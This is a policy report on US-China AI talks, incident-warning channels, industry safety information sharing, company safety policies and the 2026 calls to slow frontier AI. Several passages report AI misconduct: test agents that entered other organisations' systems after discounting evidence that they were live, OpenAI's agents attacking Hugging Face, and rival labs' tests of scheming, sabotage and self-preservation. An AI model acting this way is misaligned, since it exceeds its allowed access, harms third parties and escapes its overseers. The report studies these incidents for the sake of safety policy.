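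So far, the US treasury secretary has led the AI talks, and China has handled them through the economic and trade mechanism. As a result, senior officials who have other reasons to meet give AI regular attention. But a finance official who receives an urgent warning at night must find someone who understands it, and a trade dispute might interrupt the safety talks.

Karson and Koh say least about follow-up. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review each incident afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials and representatives from industry and cybersecurity. The review is important because it would let each government say what confused it and change the template before the next emergency, as the American and Soviet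 navies did with their signals.

Godek and Elmgren base the body on the US-China maritime talks of 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The talks were less useful in a crisis, since officials did not discuss the Hainan collision in them until five months after it happened. The model therefore suits the review better than the warning, which needs people on duty at all hours.

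### An intrusion that looks like an attack

In 2026 several American companies disclosed that AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks on their own, had entered other organisations' systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four such cases. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

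None of those cases became an international crisis. But suppose an American company is testing an agent in the same way, and the agent enters the network of a Chinese port operator. The operator's security staff see a fast, skilled intruder using computers in the United States. The intrusion might be a test that went wrong, a criminal using an American model, or an American intelligence agency preparing to disable the port, and all three could leave the same traces on the network. Xiao has warned that governments could mistake malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

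With a working channel, the American company would tell its government, which would send China the times of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and a list of the systems it had entered. The port's staff could compare this with their own records. A match would show that the sender knew what the agent had done, but it would not prove that the intrusion was accidental, because an intelligence agency would know the same details about its own operation.

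A warning would be better evidence if it arrived before the port had noticed anything and explained how to remove the agent, because an attacker would lose its access by sending it, whereas a company that had made a mistake would lose little except its reputation.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose that China at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects a prompt warning after 60 percent of accidents and a false one after 10 percent of attacks. If a warning arrives, China's estimate of the probability of an accident rises from 50 percent to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. If none arrives, it falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent.

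The second result is that silence looks more suspicious once governments expect warnings, although it may only mean that the company has not yet discovered its mistake. Supporters of the channel seldom discuss this danger. If warnings followed 95 percent of accidents instead of 60 percent, far fewer accidents would look like attacks because no warning came. Before drawing conclusions, Chinese officials could also report what they had found about the intrusion and ask whether anyone recognised it. The plan's ban on accusations should make this easier.

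Such a channel relies on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own governments. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. But Chinese companies tell the public less than American ones do. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products.

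The channel would therefore have a different weakness on each side. The US government might not learn of an accident in time to warn anyone. The Chinese government might know about an accident in China and keep quiet, with little public reporting to reveal it. Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set up the channel anyway because good domestic systems could take too long to develop.

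The intrusion in this example might not meet the proposed definition of an incident, because the port may suffer no damage and the danger to life or property may be too small. Yet a government could easily misread it. Yuyuan Tantian says both governments would need to know at once if a model escaped, and that criterion would probably cover the intrusion. A lower threshold would bring more false alarms but also give officials regular practice.

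The hardest case would be an attack that a government disguised as an accident. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile incidents by states to other channels, but the victim may not know at first whether an incident is hostile. After a few false warnings, the victim would stop believing true ones. An incident channel can help two governments that want to avoid a fight over a mistake, but it offers little protection against a government that wants to hide an attack.

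### Whether narrow talks lead anywhere

Xiao calls a sweeping US-China agreement unrealistic. She would start with narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap, such as methods for testing models, parallel exercises and shared terms for risks. American supporters of the dialogue have also focused on practical steps, the subject of a Brookings Institution discussion covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This approach does not require trust at the start, and a government loses very little if one exchange is disappointing.

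Abiri would go further and have the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices concerns the same subject, but it would leave each country free to ignore what it learns. If both countries required similar tests, a developer in either one could no longer argue that testing would put it behind foreign rivals. This would address a cause of the race, while an incident channel would mostly help the governments handle accidents resulting from it.

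Sceptics doubt that small steps lead to larger ones. The Geneva talks led to the Lima statement, but then nothing followed for almost two years. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the "uncertain promise" of the channels announced in May 2026. The dialogue might also let both governments look responsible while they compete as hard as before.

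The 2026 agreements have not yet led to any known change in how a developer tests or releases its models, or in how either country's military uses them. But the dialogue is only a few months old, and the incident channel is meant for emergencies that may not have happened yet. A better early test is whether the two governments do the routine preparatory work, such as naming the officials on duty, agreeing on a template and sending practice messages.

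### Chip controls and the price of an agreement

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American commerce department tightened its controls on AI chips again. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. IAPS had warned that Chinese developers were already renting American computing power on the scale needed for frontier models.

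Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. Chinese officials, though, see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and new controls just before a summit make an American offer of cooperation harder to believe. As in the security dilemma, each government can sincerely regard its own position as defensive.

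China still went ahead with the summit. Xi met Trump at the airport, and the two discussed AI three days after the new rules came out. In 2022, by contrast, China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The comparison suggests that the current talks can survive a dispute over chips, but China had other reasons to hold the Shenzhen summit. It was hosting a large regional meeting there, and it wanted tariff cuts and a longer trade truce. China might suspend a small technical channel more readily than it would cancel a summit.

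In principle, the United States could use the controls in a bargain, allowing more chip sales if China agreed to safety rules and let others check its compliance. But chips are hard to take back after delivery, while China could leave a dialogue or abandon a rule at any time, so the United States would give up its advantage first. The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in the Baruch Plan for a similar reason.

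The offer may also be worth less than it was. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. According to Asia Times, the common view in China was that more controls would only speed up Chinese chip development. If so, the United States loses bargaining power each year it waits, though it can wait longer if Bessent is right about the gap.

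Karson and Koh worry that China might ask for concessions before it joins an incident channel, as it has done with earlier arrangements. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel about equally threatened by AI accidents, because then neither would be doing the other a favour by joining. China would also struggle to win concessions for joining a channel that requires little of either country and limits nothing. Limits on AI development are different, because the country with fewer chips would want to know what it was getting in return.

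Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the tariff cuts they have discussed are still unfinished, so trade will take up some of the time they could spend on AI.

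## Information sharing and mutual testing between AI companies

AI companies set up a body for sharing safety information in July 2023, ten months before American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva to discuss AI. Some of them have since published safety policies and tested each other's models. Most of this cooperation required little sacrifice, and the companies' more demanding promises came to depend on what their rivals did.

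### What makes restraint pay

Drug companies profit from being first to market, but they generally don't compete by skipping safety trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They argue that these pressures are weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

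A company therefore has to consider what its rivals will do. Suppose it earns 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only it is careful, 8 if only the rival is careful, and 4 if neither is. Being careful is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to be careful. Askell and colleagues identify four changes to the payoffs that would make cooperation easier. With these invented numbers, each change lowers the threshold to 50 percent.

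| Change in the company's payoff | How it might come about |
|---|---|
| Both careful: 12 instead of 10 | Customers pay more for safe models |
| Careful alone: 2 instead of 0 | A company that comes second can still sell its model |
| Careless alone: 6 instead of 8 | Regulators fine careless companies |
| Both careless: 2 instead of 4 | An accident turns the public against the whole industry |

A company can build trust by letting rivals see how it develops its models, which gives them more reason to be careful and open themselves. Distrust can spread in the same way, so Askell and colleagues recommend that companies be somewhat forgiving in case they have misread a rival's actions. Misreadings are likely because precautions come in degrees and a company may invest too little in safety without meaning to.

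Trust would not be enough if each company gained more from being careless while the others were careful than from everyone being careful, as in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that advantage is large enough, companies have less reason to hurry.

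### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry's main body for cooperation on safety is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information. Sharing is voluntary, and the members' experts and lawyers spent the previous year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer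 has tried to prevent. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum believes this helped them make their models safer, but the update gives no examples of a company fixing a flaw after a rival's warning. The comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

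A company loses very little by reporting a jailbreak. It can fix its own model first, and it gains if the warning prevents an accident that would have brought stricter rules for everyone. It loses much more by telling a rival when its next model will be ready, because the rival can adjust its plans to get ahead. It loses even more by agreeing to delay the model, since customers may leave in the meantime. The Forum's categories do not include training plans or release dates.

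A company that warns others that its new model can help design a pathogen gives them a reason to test their own models for the same ability. The warning also reveals the company's progress, which can make a close race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

Companies may find it easier to share safety research privately than to publish it. The comment on the Forum suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers would more readily approve sending sensitive research to other developers than releasing it publicly. But legal worries remain. In a brief on incident response, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections for companies that share information responsibly. It also described how a developer might voluntarily tell a government agency about a new capability or early results from its own safety tests.

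### Whether the Forum protects its members from competition

A club of the largest developers could use safety as a reason to keep others out. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in some of what they share. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models by training smaller ones on the models' answers. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* reports that such copies reach up to 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with far less computing power, and that they speed up price competition. Preventing this copying therefore protects the three companies' revenue.

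Askell and colleagues answered the general objection by arguing that companies that agree not to compete by cutting safety can still compete on price, quality and research. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but it mostly benefits customers, so antitrust law rightly stops companies from agreeing to end it. That reason doesn't apply to a contest to skip precautions, which harms the public.

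This is a good defence of sharing jailbreaks, because a start-up would benefit as much as Google if the Forum passed them on. It is a weaker defence of sharing evidence about copying, although the companies could argue that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The Forum would be easier to defend if outsiders could see which kind its members mostly share.

Outside supervision may also make such a body more effective. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. They suggest that the institute was more successful because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties. The Forum's known agreement is voluntary.

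### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. The tests used simulated situations to check whether a model would help with harmful requests, flatter users, sabotage a task or try to preserve itself. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that each company temporarily gave the other special access with relaxed safety filters. This let the testers see more of how the models themselves behaved.

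The companies published their findings at the same time in August. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model was severely misaligned, and OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that their help included detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users and sometimes went along with their delusions.

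The companies also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own aims. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had both the highest and the lowest rates, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The average across all models was below 25 percent. The testers deliberately made the situations extreme, so these rates don't show how often the models scheme in ordinary use.

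Anthropic published a result that favoured its rival's model, o3, which is a good sign because a company that wanted only to embarrass its rival would have withheld it. Testing by a competitor can also uncover problems that a developer's own staff have missed or grown used to. But each company chose its own tests, and the results could not delay the models' release because the models were already on the market. To test a model early enough to delay its release, a rival would need access before then, and would learn commercial secrets.

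Anthropic reportedly withdrew the access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use. An outside tester with guaranteed access would be in a stronger position than a competitor that needs permission each time.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and that they promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks. They also promised to halt models that posed extreme risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said formal regulation would have to back them up.

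More companies joined later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the 12, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

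All three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, were among the six, so the commitments did little to reassure an American company that feared Chinese competition. Some of the 12 also needed no prompting from the summit. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The summit probably made more difference to companies such as Naver and G42.

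Publishing a framework is also much easier than halting a model. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that it does not guarantee any particular safety practice. The framework commits OpenAI not to release a model with dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A group of senior staff advises on whether it has done so, but OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice.

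### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can promise to be careful whatever its rivals do, or make its promise depend on what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made conditional promises, but the promises affect a rival's incentives very differently.

| Source | If this happens | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful project with good values gets close to AGI first | Stop competing and help it |
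| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax its own requirements |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | A rival passes or nears a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Possibly lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable AI | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk |
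| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Every rival with highly capable AI has strong safeguards | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | A rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that had good values, took enough care and was close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the leading developer believed this promise, it could slow down for safety work without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the leader met these conditions, so it could fail to help without clearly breaking its word.

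The promise is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That suggests a willingness to wait, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, describes the company as less concerned with AGI than when it wrote the charter. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers the promise binding.

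By contrast, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

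The conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to its rival's level, but the least careful company can still lead the others to lower theirs. The conditions also make a change easy to justify, because once one dangerous model is available, a second adds less risk. Anthropic used this reasoning in a footnote to its 2025 policy, which allowed it to lower its safeguards on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would be small. But small contributions add up, so five companies that each independently add a 2 percent chance of disaster would together add almost 10 percent.

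Retaliation in a repeated game deters a rival only if it is quick and certain enough to remove the rival's advantage. These clauses could be defended as that kind of retaliation, but OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, and even then it would stay more careful than the rival, so the rival would keep some of its advantage.

### Anthropic's changing policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. It kept a version of the promise until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped the commitment to pause but did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

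Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise based on what it expected its rivals to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it more honest to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later, but saw the new policy as giving up on hard commitments almost entirely.

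The new promises still give rivals some reason to be careful. If they can all show that they have contained the risks of their highly capable models, Anthropic will match their precautions, so they need not fear that it will overtake them by being reckless. A highly capable model here is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

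But Anthropic and two rivals might all be within weeks of building such a model, and one of the rivals might be careless. Neither promise to delay would then apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its rivals would be careful. According to the formal models, companies cut the most corners in close races like this. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when the policy does not require it, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to do so, but rivals would have to guess what it would do.

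The condition that all rivals be careful is also hard to meet. If each of five rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five will meet it is only 59 percent. Anthropic also wants strong evidence that they have met it, so rivals would have to reveal far more about their safeguards than a list of jailbreaks. Sharing information could make restraint more likely by providing that evidence.

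In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards for some models in May 2025, and some other companies adopted similar filters. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but it describes specific changes in conduct, which the Forum's published account does not.

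Anthropic describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable. It dropped its promise to pause when it had not yet reached the levels at which it expected compliance to become much harder, and perhaps impossible without government help. In Ostrom's experiments, too, agreements held better when participants had less to gain by breaking them.

### Whether competition shortens testing

The clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment comes from Anthropic, which attributed the end of its pause commitment to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. However, companies have a reason to blame rivals for unpopular decisions, and Anthropic also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

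There is less evidence about testing time. The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. One would expect this in a race, but automation could also explain it, because OpenAI was automating more of its tests so it could run them more often as it updated its models more frequently. A shorter review might contain as much testing as before, or it might miss problems that only experts with time to explore would find.

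The interval between assessments is a poor measure of their quality by itself. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Testing less often could therefore make the tests better, although it could also let a dangerous ability go unnoticed for longer.

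Faster releases can weaken testing even if no company shortens its tests. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models gave people real help with dangerous biology. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company would have to either wait for the results and fall behind rivals that did not, or go ahead with evidence about an older model.

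Figures on safety spending are even scarcer. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that its stricter security standard would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security and related tasks. Researchers can't tell from one company's estimate for one standard whether competition makes developers spend less on safety. To find out, they would need to know how many days and staff hours each developer spent testing each model, and compare models released just ahead of a rival's with models released under less pressure.

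## The 2026 call by AI companies for a slower pace

In July 2026, five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. An early copy lists 1,171 signatories and a later copy lists 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

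The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Signing did not oblige anyone to slow down.

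John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This helps in a trust dilemma, where a company that would like to hold back needs to know that its rivals would too. But signing is easy, and most of the signatories do not decide when their employers train or release models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left to start his own company, said that the plan would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

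### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

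Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out long tasks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Current models can do both. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies spent it on alignment.

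Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In one step, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that its own employees have. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.

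Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei thought the easiest of these agreements would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement.

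He compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is encouraging because neither side would have to give up AI. But limiting one way of improving AI could lead companies to work harder on another, much as the 1972 limits on launchers led to more warheads.

The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, because without them a company could promise to slow down and keep training in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggested outside evaluators for the same reason.

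### What the other companies endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of the three main rivals publicly agreed with Amodei within nine hours. The endorsements differed in how much they committed anyone to do.

| | Response to the essay | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
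| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was right, but the details needed work | None |

Musk's reply was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. It was also the least informative, because he did not say which of the three steps he supported. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, did not say what Google would accept.

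Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed safety evaluations and shared standards, while insisting that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. He worried about both losing control of powerful systems and a few organisations holding too much of the power that AI brings. A slowdown could make this concentration of power worse if it protected the leading companies.

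### Washington, Beijing and Wall Street

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. A company may accept rules that hurt its business if its rivals have to follow them too. The administration wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, and most Republicans agreed with Trump.

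Amodei accepted that competition with China limited how far American companies could slow down. He wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. For example, if American companies were eight months ahead and worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' worth of progress while their Chinese rivals made twelve, and their lead would shrink to two months.

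This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because the year or two he hopes to gain may be longer than the United States' lead over China. In that case, either China would have to slow down too or the United States would have to lengthen its lead. Amodei wants both, and supports talks with China as well as stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. But Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, so the controls that give American companies time to slow down also make China less likely to join them.

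Investors were another obstacle. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Martin, a former US Treasury official and author of *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Martin expected the stock market to push them to move fast even if they sincerely wanted to be careful. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay.

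OpenAI postponed its share offering. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do that year and could do it better while it was private. The delay was a bigger sacrifice than a statement of support, although a company can have several reasons for delaying a sale and outsiders can't tell how much safety mattered. Anthropic still went public in November.

The market later reacted more mildly than Martin feared. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, in early trading on the day it announced a training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news can move a share price, but it suggests that investors do not automatically punish a company for a short delay.

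### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, so a good motive is no defense. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

A delay in improving a product can harm customers in the same way as a cut in output. Suppose competition would have brought subscribers a better model in January, worth an extra $5 a month to each, but the companies agree to hold it back until April. Each subscriber pays the same price and loses $15 of value. With ten million subscribers, the loss is $150 million. American law lets successful private plaintiffs collect three times their damages, so the companies could owe $450 million.

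Safety is a weaker defence under antitrust law than it might seem. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court replied that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that anyone who disagrees has to persuade Congress. AI companies would get a similar reply if they defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that competition makes them move too fast.

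A common method for testing models is easier to defend, because it can help customers compare products and does not stop anyone from releasing a better one. This may explain why Altman and Amodei disagreed about what the law allowed. Amodei wanted companies to be able to discuss limiting the rate of progress, and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government would not need to take part in them. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety. He is right about tests and evaluators, but a joint promise to delay new models would be much riskier legally.

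On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. They also cite the employees' statement from July as an early stage of the coordination.

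The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety.

The weakness of the plaintiffs' case is that publicly agreeing with an essay is not obviously an agreement to do anything. Companies can reach the same opinion separately, and on 12 September nobody named a model, a date or a length of delay. More specific promises would be more useful to the companies, but they would also look more like the agreement that the plaintiffs describe. The usual way to escape a trust dilemma is a conditional promise, such as "we will wait if you wait", which antitrust lawyers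 advise companies never to send.

Congress showed little enthusiasm for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which discussions the government did not intend to prosecute, but subscribers could still bring a lawsuit like the one in California.

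The law therefore gives companies a reason to take steps they can each take alone, or to ask the government to impose the same limit on everyone. Over the next two months, the companies and the White House acted accordingly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

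Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make the accord easier to check than most of the industry's earlier promises. Meta joined the accord, though its leaders were not among those who endorsed Amodei's essay on the first day.

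Neither deadline concerns how fast a company may improve its models. Auditors could still help with pacing, because a later agreement on speed would need someone to check whether the companies complied. How much auditors contribute will depend on what access the companies give them and whether they may report their findings outside the company.

### What Anthropic did in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for an American law on frontier AI. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them") (InfoQ, 2026) is a detailed Chinese-language account of the principles and Anthropic's own measures.

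| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a developer begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a dangerous model |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like that of an employee, to check that safety measures work as described |
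| A speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | No further training or use beyond set capability levels without adequate safety and security |

Amodei thought voluntary action could not solve the problem, because a single careless company could endanger everyone. A law would also remove much of the antitrust difficulty, since each company would be obeying the government instead of bargaining with its rivals. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they caused even if they complied with the law.

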